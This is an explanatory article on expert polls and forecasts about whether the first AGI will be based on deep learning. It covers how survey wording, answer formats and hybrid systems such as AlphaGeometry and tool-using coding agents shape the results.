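# Expert polls on whether future AI systems will rest on deep learning: question wording, "I don't know" answers and majority rules

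## Background: the question, the two kinds of poll, and a forecast on the first AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and its definition varies between polls. Researchers and forecasters have argued for years about whether such a system will rest on deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots and image generators. Pollsters have asked AI researchers this question. Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, asked the users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and their combined forecast was 95 percent in November 2025.

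### What deep learning is

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers and learns the strength of their connections from data. Each unit in a network multiplies its input numbers by weights (the connection strengths), adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training consists of repeatedly giving the network an example, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next word or piece of a word. After a great many such steps, the network can do the task, often well, even though nobody has written down how to do it.

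Older methods work differently. In a spam filter with hand-written rules, a programmer decides what marks a message as spam, such as an unknown sender mentioning a lottery prize, and she can point to the line of code behind every decision. A deep-learning filter starts instead from a large set of mail that people have already sorted. Training adjusts the filter's weights until they reproduce that sorting, without anyone writing a rule about lotteries.

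Logic-based search is a second contrast with deep learning. A programmer writes facts and rules of inference in a formal language and states a goal, and the program tries chains of steps until one reaches the goal. Theorem provers work this way, as do planners that decide the order in which a robot should stack crates. The program's ability comes from the rules and from how thoroughly it searches. In its basic form, it doesn't learn from examples.

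Both methods belong to symbolic AI. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts it as a strength of that tradition that people could interpret its systems and trace their operations precisely. Learning methods removed the need to specify intelligent behaviour in advance. But machine learning includes more than deep learning. The same paper distinguishes classical statistical learning (linear classifiers, kernel methods, decision trees), which came with mathematical guarantees about performance on new data, from the work on neural networks that grew into deep learning. Neural networks brought dramatic gains with little theory to explain them. An AGI built on a future method derived from decision trees would therefore be a machine-learning system but still count as a "no".

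Many real systems combine deep learning with other methods. For example, a program can search through possible moves in a game while using a neural network to choose which moves to examine. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists both large language models and the combination of deep reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) with search as breakthroughs in which deep learning played a central role. The designer of a poll has to decide how much deep learning a mixed system must contain before it "rests on" deep learning.

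### Why people want to know

Much AI safety research uses current systems. Researchers train a neural network, look for ways it goes wrong and test fixes. Their findings apply to AGI only to the extent that AGI is developed through the same kind of training.

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), gave the name "prosaic AGI" to AGI that people build without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works, using familiar learning methods with far more computing power and a lot of adjustment. He put the chance of it at more than 10 percent, a modest figure but enough for his argument about where to direct effort. He argued that if AGI may well turn out prosaic, researchers already know roughly what they will have to make safe, so they cannot justify postponing the work by saying that the future system is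 unknown.

Christiano also bounded how much it would help to know the details of the system in advance. Suppose, as the worst case, that a safety method made for one design is useless for every other, and that the most likely design has a probability of one in four. Researchers who work only on that design have a one in four chance that their work will apply. If they knew the design in advance, their work would be certain to apply, so foreknowledge multiplies its expected value by at most four. In general, the factor is at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design.

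He had in mind details within the prosaic case, such as the network's architecture, but the same arithmetic applies to deep learning as a whole. At 95 percent probability, the factor is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so researchers who work on deep learning today would gain very little from certainty. At 50 percent, the factor is 2. A poll that moved a research funder between 95 and 50 percent would therefore matter much more than one that moved the funder from 95 to 99 percent.

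The dependence is also weaker than the worst case suggests. Christiano expected that even an AGI that involved new ideas would use many of the same techniques as a prosaic one and share some of its problems.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes a present-day version of the argument. Its first core assumption is that the current approach to developing frontier AI will remain the dominant way of increasing AI capability for the foreseeable future. The paper defends this assumption partly on historical grounds, since growth in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven the long-run improvement so far, and partly on pragmatic grounds. It also names developments that would falsify the assumption, including the field abandoning today's approach for a new one.

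But "the current paradigm" is narrower than deep learning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as training large transformers (the network design behind most language models) to predict human-made data, then fine-tuning them in several stages, after which the weights stay frozen. The paper lists spiking neurons on brain-like chips, reinforcement learning from the very start of training, and explicit models of the world as possible departures. Reinforcement learning from the start would break with the paradigm, but the result would still be deep learning by the definition above if a many-layered network did the learning. The same is true of a network that kept adjusting its weights in use, an ability the paper expects any AGI-level system to have. So a forecaster can be right that the first AGI will rest on deep learning even if safety methods tuned to today's language models fail to carry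 over to it.

A still narrower claim is that existing deep-learning architectures will reach AGI with more computing power and data, without fundamentally new approaches. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the dispute over this claim "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". Supporters point to the breadth of abilities that has appeared as models grew, and to scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power and have held steady. Opponents also expect benchmark scores to keep rising, but they doubt that the gains extend to new kinds of task. Doubters can still expect the missing ideas to be improvements to deep learning, which is one reason why surveys of researchers that seem to contradict the 95 percent figure may not do so.

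### Advance polls and classification polls

In an *advance poll*, experts say what they expect of systems that do not yet exist. In a *classification poll*, they say what kind of system an existing one is. The two polls can measure different things even when their questions are worded almost identically.

In an advance poll, experts are predicting research that nobody has done. *From AGI to ASI* judges it nearly impossible to predict the conceptual and technological changes that a true paradigm shift would bring. If that is right, a specialist's knowledge of present networks helps her only in part, and her answer depends a good deal on her general sense of how the field is going. No one can check the answers until AGI arrives, which may be after the respondents have retired.

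In a classification poll, the facts exist, but the experts may not know them because a company can keep the design of its system secret. Experts may also agree on every fact and still disagree about the words. For example, they could easily disagree about whether a system that is two-thirds neural network and one-third hand-built reasoning machinery rests on deep learning.

An invented example shows how much respondents' answers can differ between an advance poll and a later classification poll. In 2026, Ana expects AGI to need logical reasoning at its core and answers "no, it will not rest on deep learning". Ben expects one enormous network and answers "yes". Ten years later, a laboratory presents an AGI that consists of a large network with a logic-based search program attached. Ana had expected much more logic and now answers "yes, this is deep learning". Ben had expected none and now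 answers "no". Both polls split one to one, even though both respondents switched answers while keeping the same view of what deep learning is. Matching results in the two polls are therefore weak evidence that the experts foresaw anything.

Some questions on forecasting sites are also settled by how somebody classifies a system once it exists. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, is about whether the first system to meet Metaculus' published standard for general AI will really deserve the name. The answer is no if the question's author finds the system general enough to feel comfortable calling it AGI. That judgement is about generality, not deep learning, but it is made after the system exists, as it would be in a classification poll. A site could give the same task to a group of experts.

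The arrangement depends on two features that every forecasting site has. A question's *resolution* is its official settling as yes, no or void, and its *resolution criteria* are the published rules for settling it. If the criteria provide for a classification poll, a forecaster is estimating how a future group of experts will vote.

### The forecast on Metaculus

Barnett opened his question on 7 June 2020. It may stay open until 30 December 2099 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2100. It is tagged as part of Metaculus' *AGI Outcomes* (2023), a series of 56 questions about what AGI would mean for humanity in the long term.

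In October 2024 Barnett's question had 267 forecasters, with a median of 95.0 percent and a mean of 84.8 percent. In November 2025 it had 274 forecasters and again showed 95 percent. The forecast is steady, but the question draws fairly little participation for Metaculus, where about 1,800 people have forecast when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive. The number of forecasters also doesn't show how many of them have revisited their estimates since 2020.

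The median forecast is 95 percent, about ten points above the mean of 84.8. About half of the forecasts are therefore at 95 percent or above, and that half averages between 95 and 100. If both figures give every forecaster equal weight, the lower half must average between roughly 70 and 75 percent. So a sizeable minority was much less sure than the median forecaster. The median does not reflect this, because it would stay at 95 even if everyone in the lower half dropped to 10 percent.

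The 95 percent comes from Metaculus, a forecasting site that anyone can join, so the forecasters are self-selected rather than a polled group of experts. It is also a probability, whereas a percentage from a yes-or-no poll is a share of respondents. If a hundred people each put the chance of "yes" at 60 percent, the site will display 60 percent, but a poll that makes them pick the likelier answer will report 100 percent for "yes". Comparing the Metaculus number with a survey result without allowing for this difference can suggest a disagreement where none exists, or hide a real one.

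Whatever the right probability, the remaining few percent must cover every other route to AGI. One is brain emulation, a digital copy of a human brain. On a related question, forecasters gave it a 1 percent chance of being the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. Other routes include techniques nobody has thought of yet and a revival of symbolic methods.

*For the Record* (2023), an online post from the weeks after the release of ChatGPT, makes a forecast about the first superintelligence. Its "strong thesis" is that this system, if anyone ever builds it, will not use deep learning as a component at all. A superintelligence that used even a few neural-network layers to pre-process images would refute the thesis, but one that ran on chips deep learning had helped to design would not. Even apart from the difference between AGI and superintelligence, this claim is much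 stricter than a "no" on Barnett's question, because few people would describe a system as based on deep learning if it had only a handful of such layers and a core of some other kind.

No comparable boundary is available for Barnett's question. A copy of its page from November 2025 shows the heading "Resolution Criteria" with nothing beneath it, and a copy from October 2024 shows no criteria at all. It is therefore unclear whether experts would vote and, if so, which experts, on what wording and under what majority rule. The polls in the following sections are invented examples, not claims about how Metaculus would settle the question.

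## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Forecasters on Metaculus give a 95 percent chance that the first AGI will be based on deep learning. In one early 2025 survey of AI researchers, 76 percent of respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. In another, only 27 percent agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce it. One person could consistently agree with the Metaculus forecasters and with the doubters in both surveys, because the three questions differ.

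### What the two surveys asked

The larger survey was part of a study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, a panel of 24 researchers wrote a report on 17 topics in AI research. The society also surveyed the wider AI community on these topics and received answers from 475 people (AAAI, 2025). About 20 percent of them were students. Academia was the main affiliation of 67 percent, and 19 percent worked in corporate research. The 76 percent figure comes from the report's chapter on AGI and refers to respondents who doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches", which means using the same methods with more computing power, more data and larger models, will yield AGI.

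The 76 percent may rest on far fewer than 475 answers, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly more than 55 percent (about 260 people) chose reasoning, and 31 percent (about 150) chose embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body, such as a robot. If the AGI questions drew a share in that range, the 76 percent represents between about 110 and 200 people.

The smaller survey appeared in February 2025 in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field sent 1,090 emails, mostly to people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), including "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI". The 27 percent are those who agreed with that statement. Its average rating was 2.54, below the midpoint of 3. Respondents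 gave these ratings before reading a short text that Field had included to see whether it would change their views.

The other 73 percent either disagreed or chose the scale's neutral midpoint. The average answer of 2.54 limits how many could have been neutral. The share who disagreed, *d*, is lowest if everyone who agreed chose 4 and everyone who disagreed chose 1. The average is then 4 × 0.27 + 1 × *d* + 3 × (0.73 − *d*), which equals 2.54 when *d* is about 0.37. So between roughly 37 and 73 percent disagreed, anywhere from a plurality to a large majority.

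The result also varied by profession. AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. The figure for safety researchers deserves little weight because it seems to come from only seven people. All nine of the group's averages are multiples of one-seventh (3.57 is 25/7).

Field set a high bar for AGI by defining it as "AI systems that are better at STEM research than the best human scientists". A respondent could disagree with the statement because they doubted that existing methods would ever produce such a system, even if they expected those methods to produce one that matches ordinary people at most cognitive tasks. Some of the 73 percent who did not agree may have been responding more to the definition than to the methods.

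### Four claims about the first AGI

Questions about deep learning and AGI can refer to any of four claims:

1. Deep learning is part of the system.
2. Deep learning is the main part of the system.
3. Deep learning suffices, without any new idea of similar weight.
4. Present deep-learning methods suffice if developers scale them up.

Suppose all four claims are about the same system, the first AGI. If scaled-up present methods produced it, then deep learning produced it without a new idea of similar weight. If deep learning produced it without such an idea, then deep learning is the main part of the system, and so also a part of it. Each claim on the list therefore implies the one above it. A claim can't be more probable than one it implies, so the probabilities can only fall or stay level down the list.

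The size of the fall depends on what a person expects from future research. The table shows how a hypothetical forecaster divides her probability among five routes to the first AGI.

| Route to the first AGI | Her probability | Claims that would be true |
|---|---|---|
| Present deep-learning methods, scaled up | 20% | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Deep learning with smaller improvements | 30% | 1, 2 and 3 |
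| Mainly deep learning, with at least one new idea of similar weight | 45% | 1 and 2 |
| Another method, with deep learning in a minor role | 2% | 1 |
| No deep learning at all | 3% | none |

Her probability for a claim is the sum of the probabilities in the rows where the claim is true. She gives 97 percent to deep learning being part of the system and 95 percent to its being the main part, but only 50 percent to deep learning without a comparable new idea and 20 percent to scaling alone. With these beliefs, she would enter 95 percent on Metaculus and tick "unlikely" in the AAAI survey.

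Barnett's phrase "based on deep learning" is closest to the claim that deep learning will be the main part of the system. The AAAI wording is closest to the claim about scaling, but is slightly broader because "current AI approaches" include methods other than deep learning. A researcher who expected a scaled-up logical reasoner to become the first AGI would answer "likely" to AAAI's question and "no" to Barnett's. Probably few researchers hold that view, but AAAI could have excluded it by naming deep learning in its question.

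Field's statement fits the list less well, because an existing *paradigm* leaves room for new work inside it. Someone who expects a new network architecture with a better memory could count that as the existing paradigm and agree with Field's statement, while doubting that scaling alone will be enough. Field's statement is also about what "can" happen, whereas Barnett's question is about what will happen first. Someone might believe that existing methods can produce AGI at enormous expense, but that a cheaper new method will produce it first. They would agree with Field's statement and answer "no" to Barnett's question.

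The ordering shows that the surveys can be consistent with the forecast. But another AAAI result is evidence that their respondents would not have given a high probability to deep learning being the main part of the first AGI. Respondents who chose the topic of reasoning estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic (rule- and logic-based) techniques that a system would need for human-level reasoning. Of these respondents, 61.8 percent put the minimum at 50 percent or more, including 24.8 percent who put it at 75 percent or more. Anyone who expects the first AGI to be three-quarters symbolic must reject the claim that deep learning will be its main part.

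Some of the disagreement is probably real, but it is hard to tell how much. The people who choose to answer questions about reasoning probably include many who work on symbolic methods. A percentage of techniques could also mean the share of program code, the share of computing time or the importance for the result, so the same system could be half symbolic by one measure and a tenth symbolic by another.

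Respondents also marked which properties a process must have before they would call it reasoning, and only 23.7 percent marked the use of a formal system and solver. This gives a very different impression from the 61.8 percent who said that human-level reasoning requires at least half symbolic techniques. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38 percent (61.8 minus 23.7) held that view and also held that a process can be reasoning without a formal solver. The two views are compatible, since a process can count as reasoning without reaching human level. But a journalist who quoted only one result could report that researchers think reasoning machines need formal logic, or that they don't.

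### Shares of respondents and the assumption that AGI arrives

Even if the AAAI survey and Metaculus questions had been about the same claim, the 76 percent would still be a share of people and the 95 percent a probability. The 76 percent also doesn't imply that these researchers, on average, saw a 24 percent chance of success, because "unlikely" has no fixed numerical meaning. The same survey result could come from groups with different averages. If 76 out of 100 respondents put the chance at 5 percent and the other 24 put it at 50 percent, the average is about 16 percent. If the 76 instead put it at 35 percent, which many people would still call unlikely, and the others put it at 60 percent, the average is 41 percent.

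The other difference is that Barnett's question assumes that AGI will arrive. It asks what the first AGI will be based on, so a forecaster has to ignore the futures in which nobody builds one. This can greatly raise the probability she gives to deep learning, because if deep learning fails, AGI may well not arrive at all.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 percent chance that deep learning will lead to AGI before 2100, when Barnett's question is due to resolve. If deep learning fails, she sees only a 10 percent chance that another method will succeed by then. The probability that AGI arrives in time is

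0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.64,

and the probability that it rests on deep learning, given that it arrives, is

0.60 / 0.64 ≈ 0.94.

A researcher who gives deep learning a 60 percent chance of working is far from sure that it will, but her answer to Barnett's question is almost exactly the Metaculus median. If she also thinks that scaling alone would be enough in half of the cases where deep learning works, she gives scaling a 30 percent chance and answers "unlikely" in the AAAI survey.

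Her high number depends as much on her low opinion of the alternatives as on her opinion of deep learning. If she raised their chance of success from 10 to 50 percent, her answer to Barnett would fall to 0.60 / 0.80, or 75 percent, even though her view of deep learning had not changed. It is therefore a mistake to read the 95 percent on Metaculus as 95 percent confidence that deep learning will lead to AGI. A poll can avoid this ambiguity by asking separately whether AGI will arrive by a certain year and what it will rest on if it does.

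### Counting the missing ideas

A set of forecasting questions posted in November 2020 on an online forum where AI risk is often discussed asked directly how much AGI would require beyond deep learning. The post defined AGI as a unified system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Readers could give a probability to each of three routes. In the first, AGI comes from deep learning with small variations, such as a later model in OpenAI's GPT series combined with reinforcement learning and scaling. The second requires one to three more "insights on a similar level to deep learning", and the third requires more than three. The routes are mutually exclusive, so a reader's probabilities should total no more than 100 percent.

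The three-way wording improves on a single question about "current approaches" because respondents who doubt scaling can show how far they think the field has to go. It still leaves open whether the result would be deep learning, since two more insights might turn today's networks into an AGI or might replace them. Adding the probabilities of the first two routes therefore does not give the probability of an AGI based on deep learning.

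Readers also had trouble with the unit of measurement. One of them asked what an insight on a similar level to deep learning would be, and offered a list of his own. Among past advances he put on that level the development of reinforcement learning and the original design of the artificial neuron. Among possible future ones he named full brain simulation and a successor to backpropagation, which is the procedure that works out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. He placed several other breakthroughs below that level, major as they would be:

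- a way for a system to learn from sight, sound and other senses together without labelled examples;
- a breakthrough in active learning, in which a system chooses what to learn from next;
- a general method for learning representations that separate the factors behind the data and can be recombined;
- a solution to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network fail.

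He wanted to know whether people who expected more than three breakthroughs had such a list in mind or counted breakthroughs differently.

The difference could move an answer from one end of the scale to the other. Suppose a researcher expects AGI to need all four breakthroughs listed above and nothing else. By this reader's standard, none of them is on the level of deep learning, so she should choose "small variations". A colleague with the same expectations who regards each of the four as equal to deep learning should choose "more than three". Their answers differ only because they disagree about how big an idea deep learning was. Another reader, who thought deep learning was a very big deal, was surprised that many people thought AGI needed more insights of that size. He suggested charitably that they might not see deep learning as a big deal.

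The reader's list also shows that a large insight need not end deep learning. A successor to backpropagation and full brain simulation each count as one insight, but a many-layered network trained with the first would still be deep learning, while a full brain simulation would not. A pollster who wants to know about deep learning has to ask about it separately, and could define "insight" more clearly with two or three examples of advances that count and two or three that don't.

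The same set of questions shows how hard it is to fix wording once people have answered. One question was about world GDP *growth* doubling within four years, but the author had meant world GDP itself. A reader pointed out that growth doubles when it rises from 0.5 to 1 percent a year, which is a very modest change. Because people had already entered predictions, the author left the faulty questions in place and added corrected ones beside them.

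Other questions in the set separated two reasons why scaling might stop working before AGI. Developers may lack the computing power or data to continue, or they may continue and find that the gains level off. The AAAI phrase combines the two. A researcher who thinks that today's methods would succeed with a thousand times more data, but that this data does not exist, has to answer "unlikely". So does a researcher who thinks that no amount of data would help, though only this second researcher might have a serious objection to deep learning as a method.

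### What the press made of the 76 percent

Both reasons appear in press coverage of the AAAI survey. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* mentions projections that human-made training data will run out by the end of the decade. It also quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped to organise the AAAI report. He objects that current approaches "all involve training large feedforward circuits", networks in which signals pass in only one direction, and that such circuits must be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately. This objection goes beyond a shortage of data and applies to much of deep learning.

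Live Science narrowed the claim when it reported that 76 percent of the 475 researchers doubted that scaling up *large language models* would achieve AGI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, also uses the narrower term, but its text correctly refers to scaling "existing AI systems".

Language models are one of several current approaches, so anyone who doubts that any current approach will scale to AGI must also doubt that language models will. If the respondents were consistent, at least 76 percent of them doubted language models, and the altered sentence is true. But it misleadingly suggests that they had more hope for other existing methods, such as reinforcement learning combined with search, which AAAI's wording also covered.

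The change also makes it easier to mistake doubt about the fourth claim on the list for doubt about the second. Live Science correctly explains that the design behind language models is a type of deep learning. A hurried reader can go from "language models are a dead end" to "deep learning is a dead end" and conclude that researchers expect AGI to rest on something else.

Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* kept the phrase "current approaches" but turned a forecast into a criticism that the field is pursuing AGI the wrong way. A researcher may think that scaling will probably fall short and still consider it a sensible first step. Gizmodo also attributed the finding to a panel of hundreds of researchers, but the panel had 24 members and the hundreds were survey respondents. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) distinguished the panel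 from the respondents, describing the 475 answers as community feedback. Live Science called the respondents "industry experts", although two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation.

Live Science defines AGI as the point at which *machine learning systems* can learn as well as humans or better. This wrongly excludes brain emulations and purely logical programs, however capable they are. A poll that opened with this definition and then asked whether AGI would rest on deep learning would rule out most of the grounds for answering "no".

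### How large a wording effect can be

The best evidence of how much wording changes AI researchers' answers comes from a survey about the timing of AI progress. In October 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes two of the survey's questions about when machines will outperform people at everything.

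One question asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asked about the "full automation of labor", which is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to both were told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore roles for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

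Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Yet the combined answers of the 1,714 people asked about tasks gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, while those of the 774 people asked about occupations did not reach 50 percent until 2116. Grace and colleagues found a similar kind of gap in the two earlier surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap |
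|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The wording also affected how fast opinion seemed to change. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks had hardly changed, while the date for occupations had moved 28 years later. Anyone following only the occupations question would have concluded that researchers had become much more pessimistic about AI progress over those six years.

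Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, and they do not attribute all of it to wording. Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. Only the question about tasks came with the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came at the end of a series, after respondents had estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated and had thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case just beforehand may well have led them to give a later date.

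The same effect could easily occur in a poll on deep learning. Respondents who first had to name the ability that neural networks will acquire last, and then say whether deep learning will lead to AGI, might give more doubtful answers than respondents who first saw a list of recent successes. This is an argument by analogy, since the AI Impacts surveys did not include questions about deep learning in this form.

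A second comparison in the 2023 survey isolates the effect of wording better, because the event stayed the same and only the form of the answer changed. Half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and said how many years it would take for the event to become that likely. The other half saw fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability that the event would happen within each. For machines that can do every task, the 50 percent point was 17 years away in the fixed-probability answers and 34 years away, twice as far, in the fixed-period answers. The survey randomly assigned each respondent one form to use throughout, so differences between the two groups of people are unlikely to explain the gap.

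These results also limit how much the ordering of the four claims can explain, because the ordering describes what a consistent person must answer, and researchers do not always answer related questions consistently when the wording differs. One reader of the 2020 forum questions calculated that his answers to three linked questions implied 47.6 percent on a fourth, which he had intuitively put at about 41 percent. The discrepancy is small, and he found it only because he could see all four questions together. Respondents cannot notice such a discrepancy in a survey that gives different versions to different people. Pollsters who want to know whether doubts about scaling extend to deep learning as a whole should show both claims together to the same respondents.

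Better wording would not remove all disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, but it also cites a 2025 survey question that left little room for interpretation. Experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent. They presumably had the same event in mind and disagreed about how likely it was.

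### The age of the answers

AAAI and Field both published their results in early 2025, so their respondents were judging the AI systems of that time or earlier. Such judgements can quickly become outdated. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast for all tasks shifted by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

Some of the reasons behind the AAAI answers now look weaker. In the spring of 2025, Live Science reported that respondents pointed to levelling benchmark scores and to the absence of GPT-5, a model OpenAI was rumoured to be building. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and much stronger models have followed. Their success is mainly relevant to the claim about scaling. Its effect on Field's figure is less clear, because a respondent can count the newer training methods either as part of an existing paradigm or as the new ideas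 that were missing.

More recent studies of expert opinion focus on other topics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that take over AI research. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, so the two groups may plausibly also differ about scaling. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026, when experts had seen much newer models, but it is about the timing and effects of AI progress. An expert can move her date for AGI forward by ten years without changing her mind about what it will be built on, so newer dates don't show whether experts would now answer the question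 about deep learning differently.

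## Answer categories for degrees of deep-learning use

A yes-or-no question suits a system that is one large neural network or contains none. But many systems combine networks with search procedures, proof checkers, hand-written code and outside tools such as calculators and web browsers. For these, each expert has to decide how much deep learning is enough for a "yes" and how to measure it.

### How much of AlphaGeometry is deep learning?

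AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, proves geometry theorems like those set at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its symbolic engine applies hand-written rules to the known facts about a figure to derive new ones. Its language model, a neural network, proposes points to add to the figure.

*AI for Mathematics* (2026), a review of the field, explains that the two parts take turns. The engine first derives everything it can. If the theorem is not among the results, the language model proposes a new point and the engine derives whatever follows from the enlarged figure. The cycle repeats until the theorem appears. The language model is necessary because deduction alone cannot introduce new objects. For example, one way to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles is to mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite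 corner. This splits the triangle into two smaller ones with the same three side lengths, so their angles must match. The midpoint is not in the original figure, so the language model has to propose it.

One way to measure deep learning's share of a system is to count code. People wrote the engine's rules and the formal language used to state the system's problems, but nobody wrote the weights that give the network its ability. A short program can run a very large network, so counting hand-written lines gives the network a small share however much it contributes. Counting the stored weights as code would give the opposite result.

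An expert who measures computation instead has to decide which computation to count. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaGeometry's network learned from 100 million synthetic examples. The symbolic engine helps produce such examples, and according to *AI for Mathematics*, a faster engine made a larger training set possible for AlphaGeometry's successor. The share of deep learning may therefore depend on whether the expert counts only the work on a new problem or also the training and the production of training data.

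A third test is to see what fails when a part is removed. AlphaGeometry cannot prove anything without the engine, because the network only proposes points, but the engine alone can still solve problems that need no new points. Sinha and colleagues also compared AlphaGeometry, which had solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, with a purely symbolic system built around Wu's method, a classical procedure that turns geometry into algebra. The symbolic system solved 21, and AlphaGeometry combined with Wu's method solved 27. If the combination solves exactly the problems that at least one of the two systems solves, then both solve 25 + 21 − 27 = 19, and the symbolic system missed only six of the 25 that AlphaGeometry solved.

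This measure depends on how good the substitute is. Before this comparison, the published figure for Wu's method was ten problems out of 30. The new result cut AlphaGeometry's lead over its symbolic competitor from 15 problems to four, although AlphaGeometry had not changed. An expert who remembered only the older figure would have thought the network far more important.

It is equally hard to say which part of a system produced the progress. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solves 84 percent of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54 percent for its predecessor. The team improved the language model, the search, the symbolic engine and the formal language. The old formal language could express only 66 percent of the problems, and the new one can express 88 percent.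 With the old language, even a perfect network could have raised the result by only 12 percentage points. At least 18 of the 30 points gained therefore depended on people extending the language, though the network also had to propose useful geometric constructions for the newly covered problems.

### A language model with tools

The measures of deep-learning use can differ even more for a tool-using agent. In a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, a language model reads the user's request and produces a command, an ordinary program executes it, and the output goes back to the model, which produces the next command.

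Suppose a user asks such an agent for the sum of 50,000 numbers in a file. The model writes a three-line program, and the computer runs it. If the network has 100 billion weights and uses all of them, it needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations (one multiplication and one addition per weight) to produce one word or piece of a word. Writing a program of 100 words or pieces therefore takes about 20 trillion operations, while the sum itself takes about 50,000 additions. Measured by computation, well over 99.99 percent of the agent's work is deep learning.

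By amount of hand-written code, the agent is almost entirely ordinary software, including the operating system, the program that reads the file and the interpreter that executes the three lines. Removing parts gives a mixed result. The agent does nothing without the model. If the tools are removed instead, the model can still answer many other questions, but it has to add up 50,000 figures by producing text and will probably make a mistake.

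Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of reliance on deep learning alone, argues that AlphaGeometry and chatbots that run code are both *neurosymbolic*, meaning that they combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He sees their success as support for his long-held view that neural networks need symbolic components. The label is standard for AlphaGeometry. *AI for Mathematics* and Sinha and colleagues both use it, and *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026), a paper on AlphaGeometry's formal language, calls the system a milestone in neuro-symbolic reasoning.

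The usual reply is that the learned part matters most. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* gives this some support by describing the proposal of new points as the creative act that makes a proof possible, and by saying that the network's guidance matters most there. The reply is stronger for the coding agent, because its model decides whether to use a tool, writes the program and interprets the result, much as an accountant who uses a calculator is still doing the accounts herself. The reply is weaker for AlphaGeometry, because a symbolic system could match 19 of its 25 solutions without any network.

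Marcus and his opponents can largely agree on how these systems work, and the same system can be both "neurosymbolic" and "mainly deep learning". But a yes-or-no poll would probably record a factual disagreement between them, because Marcus would have reason to answer "no" and his opponents "yes".

### Checklists of methods

A pollster can avoid the forced choice by letting experts tick every method that matters. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used such a checklist in an advance poll of 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013. Respondents could mark any number of research approaches that "might contribute the most" to developing "high-level machine intelligence", which the poll defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

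| Option (in simplified wording) | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Architectures that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscience has uncovered | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Emulation of a whole brain | 29.0% |
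| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Unlisted methods that some researcher already knows | 23.7% |
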